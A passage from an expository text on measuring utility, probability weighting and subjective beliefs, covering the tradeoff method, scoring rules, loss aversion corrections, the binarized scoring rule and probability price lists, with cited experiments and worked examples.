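The right sides are identical, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(16). The weight affects the size of the steps in dollars, but the steps are equal in utility whatever the weight is. The analyst only has to use the same chance throughout and keep the varying amounts ranked above the reference amounts (or always below them), since otherwise the weight would change. She doesn't need to know the probability, so the lotteries could depend on whether an operation succeeds, as long as the respondent's view of its chances stays the same.

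### What people answered

Wakker and Deneffe tested the method on 54 people, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. The outcomes were years of life, and the researchers gave no exact probabilities. The sequence started at 6 years, and the 41 people with usable answers gave average values of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. A second group imagined investments whose returns depended on an election. After rescaling, the two groups' utility curves had about the same curvature.

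The researchers then put standard gamble questions to 20 people from the first group and nearly everyone in the second, using each person's first and last amounts as the two prizes. An expected utility maximiser would find x₁ as good as a 25% chance of x₄. The table shows the average answers, with the inverse-S agent's answers for comparison.

| Sure outcome | Expected utility | Inverse-S agent | Life-years | Money |
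| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 25% | 18% | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| x₂ | 50% | 65% | 69.8% | 56.3% |
| x₃ | 75% | 93% | 87.5% | 79.3% |

Without a correction for probability weighting, the standard gamble makes people look far more averse to risk than the tradeoff method does, especially with years of life. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that utility is much more curved for years of life than for money. The tradeoff answers suggest instead that the difference comes from how people weight probabilities.

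But inverse-S weighting doesn't explain all of it, because it would lower the first answer below 25%, and people gave answers well above that. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people who have to answer with a probability also pay more attention to probabilities, and so dislike the gamble more. A formula that corrects only for weighting would not account for this effect.

### Measuring the weighting function

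The analyst can use amounts with known utilities to measure w. In *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, Abdellaoui (2000) asks for the probability at which a gamble between the highest and lowest amounts on the list is as good as a sure amount in between. For the inverse-S agent, $29.80 lies halfway in utility between $16 and $43.50. This agent finds $29.80 as good as a 65% chance of $43.50 with $16 otherwise, so w(0.65) = 0.5. The pessimistic agent's answer to the corresponding question is 71%, and the expected utility maximiser's is 50%. In general, if the list has k steps and the sure amount is j steps above the lowest, the answer has a decision weight of j/k.

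The analyst can measure utility and probability weighting for each person separately, without assuming a formula for either. Abdellaoui found concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses, and his weighting functions agreed with earlier estimates.

van de Kuilen and Wakker (2011), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes Toward Risk and Ambiguity*, reduce the number of questions by looking for midpoints of the weighting scale. For example, the analyst can ask the inverse-S agent what chance of $43.50 is as good as a 65% chance of $29.80, with $16 otherwise in both cases. The larger prize is four equal steps of utility above $16 instead of two, so it needs half the weight. Her answer of 18% therefore has a weight of 0.25.

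Abdellaoui's second step asks about probabilities after the first has asked about amounts, which could bring back the distortion in the standard gamble. He tried to avoid it by inferring the probabilities from choices. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, instead varied only the outcomes in both steps, again using years of life. They interviewed 51 economics students individually. These are the median weights when they fitted a power function to each person's utility:

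| Probability | Inverse-S agent | Bleichrodt and Pinto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.224 |
| 25% | 0.291 | 0.320 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.462 |
| 75% | 0.568 | 0.630 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.677 |

More than 80% of the students had weighting functions that were steep at both ends, and none had a linear one. But for probabilities between 10% and 90%, the group's weights didn't differ significantly from a straight line. These students departed from expected utility mostly when outcomes were almost impossible or almost certain.

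The inverse-S agent's parameter of 0.61 is typical for gains of money. Bleichrodt and Pinto list other estimates: 0.56 from Camerer and Ho, 0.60 from Abdellaoui and 0.71 from Wu and Gonzalez. Their own average for years of life was 0.67 or 0.71, depending on how they filled in the utilities between the measured points. Across these estimates, the weight of a 10% chance only varies from 0.17 to 0.19, while the weight of a 90% chance varies from 0.66 to 0.79. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameter at 0.69 and Abdellaoui at 0.70.

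### Errors along the chain

Each answer in the tradeoff method becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake shifts every later amount. Wakker and Deneffe note that if errors are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth amount is about three times the error in the first.

The inferred utilities behave differently from the amounts, because the analyst sets the two ends of the list at 0 and 1. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, shows that errors then do the most damage in the middle. In a list of n steps, the variance of the ith utility is proportional to

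i(1 − i/n) / w².

The middle of an eight-step list has twice the variance of the middle of a four-step list. A small weight on the varying prize also magnifies the errors.

For long lists of amounts, Blavatskyy recommends using the tradeoff method only to find the probability with a weight of one half, which is about 65% for the inverse-S agent. The analyst then asks for the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays the better of two amounts with that probability and the worse one otherwise. The utility of the certainty equivalent is exactly halfway between the utilities of the two amounts, and she can repeat the step to keep halving the intervals. If all types of question produce equally large errors and the weight in the tradeoff questions is at most one half, this is more accurate than using the tradeoff method throughout for lists of 19 or more amounts, but most experiments measure only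 four to six. The procedure also requires comparisons with sure amounts, which the tradeoff method avoids in case certainty has a special appeal.

Bleichrodt and Pinto simulated their procedure with random errors in individual answers. When those errors had a standard deviation of 5%, the error in the group's weights had a standard deviation of at most 4.8% of the weight. This suggests that group averages are fairly reliable, but one person's curve is less so because errors partly cancel across people.

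A different kind of error makes utility look more linear than it is. Adding the same amount every time is an easy way to get through the questions, and 16 of Wakker and Deneffe's 81 subjects did so. The analyst can't tell from one list of answers whether such a person has linear utility or is answering without thinking, but she can check by repeating some questions with different reference amounts.

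### Why a respondent might overstate her answers

Chained questions also give a paid respondent a reason to misreport. Suppose a risk-neutral person answers the first two questions in the example, and the experimenter picks one at random to determine her payment. For the chosen question, a computer draws an amount between $0 and $100. If the amount is at least as high as her answer, she plays the lottery with that amount and $4. Otherwise she plays the other lottery.

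Her true answer to the first question is $21. If she says $40 instead, she sometimes misses a lottery she would have preferred, which costs her 90 cents on average if the first question counts. But the second question now offers her an even chance of $40 or $9 instead of $21 or $9, which raises its value to her by $3.37, so she gains by overstating. Her answers then run from $16 to $40 to $45, and an analyst would conclude that each further dollar adds more utility than the last.

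Glenn Harrison raised this problem in 1986. Wakker and Deneffe avoided it by asking hypothetical questions, and Bleichrodt and Pinto paid a flat fee. Not tying pay to answers may do little harm, since Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) found no significant differences between paid and unpaid answers in four standard risk tasks given to private investors, professional investors and students. But Carvalho objects that Abdellaoui's method assumes honest answers, and proposes measuring w with scoring rules once the utility function is known.

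A payment scheme called Prince, published in 2021, removes the reason to overstate. Before the first question, each subject draws a sealed envelope that describes a choice between two options. The experimenter tells her to treat her answers as instructions for that choice, then opens the envelope at the end and gives her the option her answers select. Exaggerating can't improve the options, because they were fixed before she answered. Suppose the envelope offers an even chance of $30 or $4 against an even chance of $16 or $9. A subject who said that the two lotteries would be equally good with $21 in place of the $30 gets the first one.

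The experimenter prepares the envelopes before knowing which questions the chain will produce, so an envelope may contain a choice that the subject's answers don't settle. The subject then chooses on the spot. This happened with one of the nine envelopes opened when the scheme's designers used the tradeoff method with 80 students in Rotterdam. The students' utility was close to linear, with a median curve near money to the power 0.96. Another 54 students made hypothetical choices, which were noisier but gave similar results overall. Linear utility, which the example agents have, is therefore a reasonable approximation for stakes of this size.

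Prince doesn't solve every problem with random payment, because the envelope is still drawn at random and someone who reduces the whole session to one lottery can still combine her answers. Prince's designers hoped that holding the envelope with the real choice would make a subject think about that choice alone. They found standard preference reversals in only 11% of subjects and opposite ones in 7%, a difference that chance could explain. But when Baillon and colleagues gave subjects sealed envelopes, the envelopes did not significantly reduce hedging.

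### How far do the measured weights apply?

A weighting function can depend on which questions are asked. In two datasets with 481 and 100 participants, people distorted probabilities less when they saw many different probabilities and few different amounts than when they saw the reverse. Averages over many studies fit the inverse-S shape, but estimates differ systematically with the measurement procedure. Much of the variation between studies is still unexplained.

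Studies are harder to compare because one parameter can mix two reasons why a person gives winning a low weight. Gambling may not appeal to her, or she may respond too little to differences between probabilities. *Measuring Probabilistic Risk Attitudes* (Nascimento, Ng and Gonzalez, 2025) defines separate measures of these, called attractiveness and discriminability, that work for any weighting function, including one that jumps near certainty. Earlier researchers used rough proxies for both.

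The measured weights may also fit more than one theory. *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries* argues that, for two-outcome lotteries, inverse-S weighting is numerically almost indistinguishable from a rival model in which a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them and an outcome's rank plays no special role. The tradeoff method and Abdellaoui's second step use only lotteries with at most two outcomes. The utilities they yield are fairly robust to the choice of theory, because the weight cancels in any theory that gives the better outcome a fixed weight. The weights are less robust, because a rival theory that fits them equally well can make different predictions for lotteries with three or more outcomes.

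## What does a scoring rule extract from someone who weights probabilities?

The methods described so far measure how someone values money and chances, but an investor or an experimenter often wants to know what she thinks will happen. A proper scoring rule elicits such beliefs by paying her according to the probability she reports and what then happens. The most common version is the quadratic scoring rule. If she reports probability r for an event, it might pay her

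100[1 − (1 − r)²] dollars if the event occurs, and

100[1 − r²] dollars if it doesn't.

A report of 1 pays $100 or nothing, and a report of 0.5 pays $75 either way.

Suppose she believes that the event has probability p. Her expected payment is 100[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²], which rearranges to

100[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p, so a risk-neutral person does best by telling the truth. Misreporting by ten percentage points lowers her expected payment by only $1.

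Other proper rules have the same structure. Let V(p) be the expected payment of an honest forecaster with belief p. For the quadratic rule, V(p) is 100[1 − p(1 − p)], a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at one half. Each report is a straight line on the same graph, showing how its expected payment varies with the forecaster's belief. The line's ends are the report's payments for the two outcomes. Because V is convex, the line for report r touches the curve at r and lies on or below it everywhere else, so no other report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. Savage showed in 1971 that every proper rule for finitely many outcomes comes from a convex function in this way (recounted in Liu and Saona, 2026, *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*). The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, comes from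 a different convex curve.

### Risk aversion pulls reports towards one half

Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 0.75 chance of success. The honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays $75 for sure. If she is risk averse enough, she prefers the sure $75.

She can usually do better than either the honest report or the sure $75. Suppose her utility for z dollars is −e^(−θz), where θ measures her risk aversion. With θ = 0.023, she values an even chance of $100 at about $26, and finds the honest report and the sure $75 about equally good. Her best report is 0.63, which pays $86 or $60 and is worth about $78 to her. A risk-averse expected utility maximiser with a smooth utility function moves her report towards one half without reaching it, because near one half the two payments are so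 similar that she is almost risk neutral about the difference.

A designer who knows θ can change the payments to make honesty optimal again. Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper for this analyst exactly when replacing each payment s by e^(−θs) produces lines that touch a positive concave curve from above. This is Savage's picture upside down, because e^(−θs) falls as the payment rises. For θ = 0.023, one such rule pays

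−ln[0.1 + 0.9(r − x)²] / 0.023 dollars,

where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. At a belief of 0.75, the honest report now pays $81 or $22. This is worth $57 to her, while a report of 0.5 pays only $49.

Alternatively, the designer can keep the ordinary rule and work back from the report to the belief. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, show how to do this for exponential utility. The designer multiplies the reported probability of each outcome by e^(θ × payment), then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the analyst's report of 0.63, this recovers her belief of 0.75.

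A designer who doesn't know how risk averse the analyst is can learn much less about her beliefs. Liu and Saona find that only two kinds of rule are proper for every value of θ, apart from some freedom in how to treat reports of exactly 0 or 1. The first kind ignores the report. The second pays a high amount if the outcome she called more likely occurs and a low amount otherwise, so it reveals only whether her belief is above or below one half. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, rather than varying amounts of money, can elicit exact probabilities from a wider range of people.

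In laboratory experiments, however, this kind of risk aversion should have little effect. Chambers and colleagues note that most estimates of θ, measured per dollar, are around 0.001 or lower. Even with θ = 0.01 and payments between $0 and $10, an expected utility maximiser would misreport by at most about a tenth of the true probability. Under the quadratic rule, someone whose belief is 0.75 would report 0.74. Larger distortions in experiments with small stakes must have another cause.

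A proper rule may also fail to make the analyst do any research. Suppose she starts at 0.5, and an investigation would move her to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. In one of Liu and Saona's examples, a rule pays 1 if she names the likelier outcome correctly and 0 otherwise. A risk-neutral analyst would pay up to 0.25 to investigate. A moderately risk-averse analyst would pay slightly more, 0.263, but an extremely risk-averse one would pay almost nothing. When payments have fixed upper and lower limits, the strongest incentive to investigate comes from a rule whose payment depends only on the outcome and on whether her report is above or below her starting belief. Such a rule gives her no reason to report her exact belief, so a designer may have to choose between motivating research and getting a precise report.

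### The best report under probability weighting

Now suppose that utility equals money and the forecaster weights probabilities by rank. If she reports more than one half, the event is the better outcome for her, because she earns more when it occurs. It therefore gets the weight w(p), and the quadratic rule is worth

w(p) × 100[1 − (1 − r)²] + [1 − w(p)] × 100[1 − r²].

This is the expected payment of a risk-neutral person whose belief is w(p), so the best report is w(p) if w(p) is above one half. Otherwise, the value falls as r rises above one half, so she shouldn't report more than one half.

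If she reports less than one half, she earns more when the event doesn't occur. That outcome now gets the weight w(1 − p), which leaves 1 − w(1 − p) for the event. By the same argument, her best report in this range is 1 − w(1 − p), provided that it is below one half. For anyone who gives an even chance a weight of at most one half, as both example agents do, the best report is therefore

- w(p), if that is above one half;
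- 1 − w(1 − p), if that is below one half;
- exactly one half, if neither condition holds.

The inverse-S agent reports 0.57 when her belief is 0.75. She reports 0.5 for every belief from about 0.35 to 0.65. At a belief of 0.6, for example, she gives the event a weight of 0.47 when betting on it and 0.63 when betting against it. She wants neither bet at even odds, so she reports 0.5 and takes the sure $75. The table compares her reports with those of the pessimistic agent and the expected utility maximiser with square-root utility.

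| Belief | Expected utility, square-root utility | Inverse-S agent | Pessimistic agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Reports for beliefs below one half mirror those for beliefs above it. The inverse-S agent reports 0.43 at a belief of 0.25 and 0.57 at a belief of 0.75. Her reports for an event and its opposite therefore add up to 1, as honest reports would, so an analyst can't detect the distortion by asking about both. The agent also has more reason to misreport than she had under the BDM mechanism. At a belief of 0.75, honesty would cost her the equivalent of about $3.30.

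Carvalho proves that even if the designer adjusts the payments to offset curved utility exactly, a rank-dependent forecaster reports her decision weights instead of her beliefs. This holds for any proper rule and any number of outcomes. With the inverse-S weighting function, a belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.607. If every payment is a loss, she uses her weighting function for losses, and Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of that function gives a report of 0.743. Subtracting a fixed sum from every payment can therefore change her report. A rival model of how people weight ranked outcomes predicts a report of 0.569 for the same belief.

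### Correcting reports with dice

An analyst who knows both functions can recover the belief behind any report other than one half. Take a report r above one half, and let H and L be the higher and lower payments it offers. Raising the report slightly increases H in proportion to 1 − r and reduces L in proportion to r. At the best report, the gain and the loss balance:

w(p) u′(H) (1 − r) = [1 − w(p)] u′(L) r,

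where u′ is the slope of the utility function. Solving for the belief gives

p = w⁻¹( r u′(L) / [r u′(L) + (1 − r) u′(H)] ),

where w⁻¹ turns a decision weight back into a probability. If utility equals money, the slopes cancel and p = w⁻¹(r), which turns the inverse-S agent's report of 0.57 back into 0.75.

Measuring each person's utility and probability weighting functions would take many questions. In *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) instead asked each subject to report probabilities for dice rolls, whose true probabilities are known. This gave them a curve linking her reports to true probabilities. If she reports 0.57 for an event involving a share price and also reports 0.57 for a dice event with a 75% chance, the corrected probability for the share price event is 0.75. The curve captures the combined effect of utility and probability weighting,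 so the analyst doesn't have to separate them.

In their experiment, subjects first made 100 judgments about shares on the Amsterdam exchange. They saw a graph of each share's price from January to June of an unnamed year and reported the probability that its price on 31 December fell within a marked range. They then made 20 judgments about two ten-sided dice, such as the probability that the total would be between 1 and 25. One treatment paid for a single randomly chosen judgment and another paid for all 120, with a maximum of €20 in both. A variant of the second treatment asked subjects to report a number, without calling it a "probability".

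The instructions used a thought experiment about snow in Amsterdam in March to explain the incentives. If snow fell in 35 of 100 years, someone who reported 30% every year would earn 770,000 points in total, while reporting 35% would earn 772,500. Subjects tried other percentages and saw that the matching report always earned the most. This argument is about long-run totals, so it gives a risk-averse person no reason to report honestly on a single event. Subjects also read that the real judgments had no right or wrong answers.

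Only one of the 20 dice questions had a true probability of one half, so honest subjects would have reported one half 5% of the time. The 93 subjects reported it 15.3% of the time, an excess that is hard to reconcile with smooth expected utility. The inverse-S agent, who can only report whole percentages, would report it even more often, on 7 of the 20 questions (35%). Some of the subjects were in the treatments that paid for every judgment, where good and bad scores partly offset each other and the total is less risky.

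The dice curve can't correct a report of exactly one half, because a whole range of beliefs may produce that report. Thammaiah (2011) points out in his undergraduate thesis, *Finding True Beliefs*, that the curve also extends poorly to events with more than two outcomes. He instead derives a correction for any number of outcomes from the utility and weighting functions. He tested it with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their uncorrected reports showed no bias on average, and the correction made them significantly less accurate. He suggests that the workers may have been risk neutral about such small sums, misunderstood the payments or ignored them. The correction may also have failed because he measured their weighting functions with a different kind of question, and such functions often transfer badly. The dice method avoids this risk by calibrating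 each person on the same kind of question.

### Loss aversion has the same effect

A forecaster may also report one half because she dislikes falling short of what she expected. Suppose that she compares each payment with her own valuation of the gamble, and a shortfall counts λ times as much as an equally large surplus. If she weights probabilities correctly and values money linearly, this comparison gives the better payment a weight of

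p / [p + λ(1 − p)]

when p is its probability. With λ = 2, she reports 0.5 for every belief from one third to two thirds, and 0.6 at a belief of 0.75. Her reports are so close to the inverse-S agent's that an experimenter would struggle to tell the two apart.

This explanation suggests a simple correction, which is to treat the sure payment for a report of one half as the baseline and divide every shortfall from it by a fixed number. If that number equals λ, the division cancels her loss aversion and she reports truthfully. A later experiment at the University of Amsterdam tested this on 183 people, who reported probabilities for 20 random draws with known odds. The ordinary rule paid between €3 and €15, with €12 for a report of one half. The corrected rule divided shortfalls from €12 by 3.7, a value that came from earlier estimates of how people in general respond to losses and weight probabilities.

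| Shortfalls divided by | Reports of exactly one half | The same, when the true probability was about 0.45 or 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary rule) | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| 1.5 | 23.5% | 39.3% |
| 3.7 | 10.1% | 22.8% |
| A number set for each person | 16.0% | 24.0% |

Under the ordinary rule, the inverse-S agent would report one half 35% of the time in this experiment, close to the subjects' actual rate. Dividing shortfalls by 3.7 made average reports almost identical to the true probabilities. This adjustment and the milder one each cut the average error roughly in half. Setting the divisor separately for each person worked no better, perhaps because each divisor relied on a single choice among twelve coin flips.

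The adjustment doesn't suit everyone. A risk-neutral person whose shortfalls are divided by 3.7 gains by exaggerating. If her belief were 0.5, she would report either 0.79 or 0.21. In the group with individual adjustments, 14% chose the coin flip that a risk-neutral person would choose, so a uniform adjustment probably leads some honest forecasters to exaggerate, even as it improves reports on average.

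### Removing the flat region with a bonus

The inverse-S agent's reports stick at one half because the better and worse outcomes switch there. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, prevent the switch by adding a fixed sum to the payment for one of the outcomes. Suppose the quadratic rule pays an extra $100 whenever the event occurs. The event is then never the worse outcome, so its weight is always w(p), which is also her best report. The inverse-S agent reports 0.42 at a belief of 0.5, 0.47 at 0.6 and 0.57 at 0.75. Each belief now leads to a different report, so the analyst can convert her reports back into beliefs.

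The bonus also reveals probability weighting. If the analyst asks about the opposite event and moves the bonus to it, the inverse-S agent with a belief of 0.5 again reports 0.42, so her two reports add up to 0.84 instead of 1.

Carvalho uses the same device to measure the weighting function itself. Once the designer has offset any curvature in utility, a report about an event with a known probability, such as a biased coin landing heads, directly gives w at that probability. The forecaster has no reason to misstate it, whereas the chained questions in the tradeoff method reward exaggeration. Kothiyal and colleagues did not test their method in an experiment. It also has a practical drawback, because an analyst who earns an extra $100 if a project succeeds has a stake in its success. This could matter if she can influence the project or finds it hard to be objective.

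### When a person has no single probability

Some people believe a range of probabilities rather than a single one. For example, someone may think the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 and be unwilling to narrow it further. If she is averse to ambiguity, she may judge each gamble by its lowest expected payment over that range.

Chambers and colleagues prove a theorem that covers such people and many others. It applies to anyone who prefers more money, whose preferences have no sudden jumps, and who likes to spread risk. The last condition means that if she likes two payment plans equally, she likes a plan that pays their average in every case at least as much. The theorem holds for any continuous scoring rule under which honesty is a risk-neutral person's only best choice. It describes her best report using a hypothetical market with two kinds of ticket. One pays $1 if the event occurs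 and costs p dollars, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't and costs 1 − p dollars. She may buy or sell as many tickets as she likes, with a budget of V(p), the expected payment the scoring rule gives an honest forecaster with belief p. She has exactly one best report, which is the price p at which access to this market is worth least to her.

This follows from the two payments that her best report gives her. When the price equals that report, these payments use up her whole budget, and she can afford nothing better. At any other price p, they cost less than her budget, because her budget V(p) is the highest expected payment that any report can earn. She could buy them and have money left over, so the market is worth more to her.

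A risk-neutral person with a single belief would bet without limit at any price that differs from it, so the market is worth least to her when the price equals her belief. Someone who cares only about the worst case never bets, so only her budget matters to her. Under the quadratic rule, that budget is smallest at a price of one half, so she reports one half whatever she knows about the event.

The person with a range of probabilities won't bet at prices inside her range and would bet without limit at prices outside it. She therefore reports the point in the range where V is lowest, which under the quadratic rule is the point closest to one half. If her range is 0.6 to 0.8, she reports 0.6, which pays $84 or $64 and has a lowest expected payment of $76 over her range. The lowest expected payment is $75 for a report of 0.7, which pays $91 or $51, and $72 for a report of 0.8. If her range included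 one half, she would report one half.

When the inverse-S agent believes an event has probability 0.75, she gives it a weight of 0.57 if she bets on it and 0.71 if she bets against it. In each case, she uses the weight that is less favourable to her bet. She therefore values every bet on the event exactly as a person with the range 0.57 to 0.71 would, and no scoring rule paid in money can distinguish them. The same is true of any agent with linear utility for whom w(p) and w(1 − p) never add up to more than 1.

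A bonus can reveal the other end of the range. If the quadratic rule pays an extra $100 when the event doesn't occur, the person with the range 0.6 to 0.8 reports 0.8, and the inverse-S agent with a belief of 0.75 reports 0.71. Chambers and colleagues show that varying such bonuses can uncover the whole set of probabilities, even when the event has more than two outcomes.

To tell whether the range comes from ambiguity or from probability weighting, the analyst needs events with known odds. For a dice roll with a 75% chance, a person who is averse only to ambiguity reports 0.75, while the inverse-S agent reports 0.57. Using the dice reports to correct reports about a share price therefore recovers the inverse-S agent's belief, but it does not change the ambiguity-averse person's report of 0.6, which is at the cautious end of the probabilities she considers possible.

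## Can paying in chances of a prize recover true beliefs?

A scoring rule paid in money offers a forecaster a different pair of amounts for every report, so her answer depends on her attitude to risk as well as on what she believes. An experimenter can instead offer a single prize and let the report determine the forecaster's chance of winning it. Under the binarized scoring rule, someone who reports probability r wins, say, $100 with probability

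1 − (1 − r)² if the event occurs, and

1 − r² if it doesn't.

These are the payments of the quadratic rule with dollars replaced by percentage points. A report of 0.8 gives her a 96% chance of the prize if the event occurs and a 36% chance if it doesn't.

*Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) traces the idea to the statistician Cedric Smith, who in 1961 suggested rewarding people with lottery tickets. Smith said he had adapted it from Savage's 1954 book, but in 1971 Savage credited Smith. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used lottery tickets in a 1979 bargaining experiment to make players act as if they were risk neutral. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) named the scoring rule and showed that the same method can elicit means and medians.

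### Why payments in money are not enough

Schlag and van der Weele prove that no rule paying fixed sums of money can elicit exact probabilities from every expected utility maximiser. Suppose a rule pays H if the event occurs and L if it doesn't, and both amounts vary with the report. If honesty is best for someone with belief p, a tiny change in her report must leave her expected utility unchanged:

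p u′(H) H′ + (1 − p) u′(L) L′ = 0,

where H′ and L′ are the rates at which the payments change with the report. Rearranging gives

u′(L) / u′(H) = −p H′ / [(1 − p) L′].

The right side depends only on the rule and the belief, while the left side depends on the person's utility function unless H and L are equal. H − L has to increase with the report, so H and L can be equal for at most one report, which is one half under the quadratic rule.

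With a single prize, only the utilities of winning and not winning matter, so the slope of the utility function is irrelevant.

### With reduction, any weighting function will do

Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability p and multiplies out the two stages to get her overall chance of winning. This chance varies with her report r exactly as the expected payment of the quadratic rule does, so it is highest when r = p. Because there is only one prize, a rank-dependent agent always prefers a higher chance of winning it, whatever her weighting function, so she reports her true belief. The inverse-S agent with a belief of 0.8, who reports 0.61 when the quadratic rule pays money, now reports 0.8.

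Hossain and Okui extend the proof to any theory in which people always prefer a higher chance of the better prize. Under Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory, which replaces each probability directly with its weight, the proof holds only if the losing prize does not count as a gain. If winners received $10 and losers $9, the theory predicts that the inverse-S agent would prefer a 5% chance of winning to a 50% chance.

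In Hossain and Okui's experiment, 153 students at Hokkaido University saw how many balls of each colour an urn contained and reported the probability of drawing a particular colour. Each student answered one paid question under the binarized rule and another under the quadratic rule. Reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. However, the analysis left out some of the least accurate reports, and students had read about both rules before answering.

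Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, tested the two rules on separate groups of 60 people at the University of Melbourne and excluded no answers. When the true probability was not one half, risk-averse people missed it by an average of 15 percentage points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the rules for the other participants.

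Erkal and colleagues classified people as risk averse if they chose a sure 50 units over most gambles for 100. The inverse-S agent would count as risk averse, because she accepts only gambles with at least a 70% chance of winning. Curved utility should matter little for stakes of about 20 Australian dollars, so the binarized rule may have helped mainly by removing the effect of probability weighting.

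Other evidence on lottery tickets is mixed. Reinhard Selten and two colleagues found in 1999 that tickets were worse than money at making people behave as if they were risk neutral. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found that tickets made utility effectively linear in a belief task with the quadratic rule.

### Without reduction, the rule exaggerates or hides beliefs

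Now suppose the pessimistic agent has compound independence instead. She first replaces each chance of winning $100 with its certainty equivalent, then values the gamble on the event. For a report above one half, the event is the better outcome, so it gets a weight of w(p) = p². As a fraction of $100, the rule is worth

V(r) = p²(2r − r²)² + (1 − p²)(1 − r²)².

The slope of V is

4r(1 − r)(3p² − 1 − r),

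so her best report is 3p² − 1, or 3w(p) − 1, provided that this lies between one half and 1. At a belief of 0.8, it is 3 × 0.64 − 1 = 0.92.

The table shows what different reports offer her at that belief.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event occurs | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance | Value to the pessimistic agent, stage by stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% | $64.00 |
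| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% | $64.03 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% | $63.65 |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% | $62.36 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% | $59.90 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | $56.25 |

She discounts a 36% chance of winning much more heavily than a 96% chance, so she gives up some of the smaller chance to raise the larger one. At more moderate beliefs, her pessimism about the event matters more, and she reports one half for every belief between 0.29 and 0.71. She reports 1 for every belief above about 0.82. An analyst could recover her exact belief only within two narrow bands.

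Changing the order of the draws doesn't help. Hossain and Okui implement the rule by drawing a number K between 0 and 1 and paying the prize if the squared error of the report is below K. Suppose the experimenter draws K before anyone knows whether the event has occurred. With a report of 0.8, the agent is certain to lose if K is below 0.04, is certain to win if K is above 0.64, and otherwise wins only if the event occurs. Valuing these three possibilities by rank gives the same V(r) as before.

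This version also shows why compound independence does not guarantee honest reporting. Raising the report from 0.8 to 0.9 turns a 3% chance of losing outright and a 17% chance of winning outright into bets on the event. The change helps her for some values of K and hurts her for others, and compound independence doesn't determine how she weighs the gains against the losses.

### Treating a belief like a known chance

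Someone can multiply known chances perfectly and still violate the assumption behind the binarized rule. The proof combines the stated chance of winning with the forecaster's own probability for an event, such as a rise in a share price. This requires her to have a single probability for the event and treat it exactly like the known odds of a die. Healy (2026) calls this subjective-objective reduction in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides.

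The person who thinks the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, and judges bets by the worst case, doesn't satisfy it. She may have no trouble multiplying the probabilities for a coin toss followed by a die roll, but when the first stage is the weather, she has no single probability to multiply. Under the binarized rule she reports 0.6, as she does when the quadratic rule pays money. If the experimenter asks about dry weather instead, she reports 0.4. Her two answers add up to 1, so the experimenter learns nothing from them about her uncertainty.

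Healy proves that people must satisfy this stronger kind of reduction to report honestly under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule. Rescaling means changing how fast the chances of winning fall with squared error, and adding a fixed chance of winning for either outcome. Someone who violates the reduction might still report honestly under a particular version.

### The probability price list

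The probability price list elicits beliefs through a series of simpler choices. Each row offers two bets with the same prize:

| Row | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 if the event occurs | $100 with a 1% chance |
| 2 | $100 if the event occurs | $100 with a 2% chance |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 100 | $100 if the event occurs | $100 with a 100% chance |

The respondent chooses in every row, or states the row at which she switches from A to B. The experimenter then draws one row at random and gives her the option she chose there. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) credits David Grether with proposing this scheme in 1981 and Edi Karni with studying it formally in 2009, but notes that the basic idea is already in Savage's 1954 book.

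The list is a form of random task payment, so honest answers require only the same assumption, statewise monotonicity, which Healy calls statewise dominance in his slides. If her belief is 0.8 but she claims to switch at 90%, she does no better in any row, and in rows 81 to 89 she gets a bet on the event though she would prefer the known chance.

Probability weighting doesn't bias the answer if she weights events and known chances in the same way. The bet on the event is worth w(0.8) to her and a known chance k is worth w(k), so she is indifferent when k = 0.8. If she dislikes unfamiliar events, her switch point, the known chance she finds as good as the bet, may be lower than her belief.

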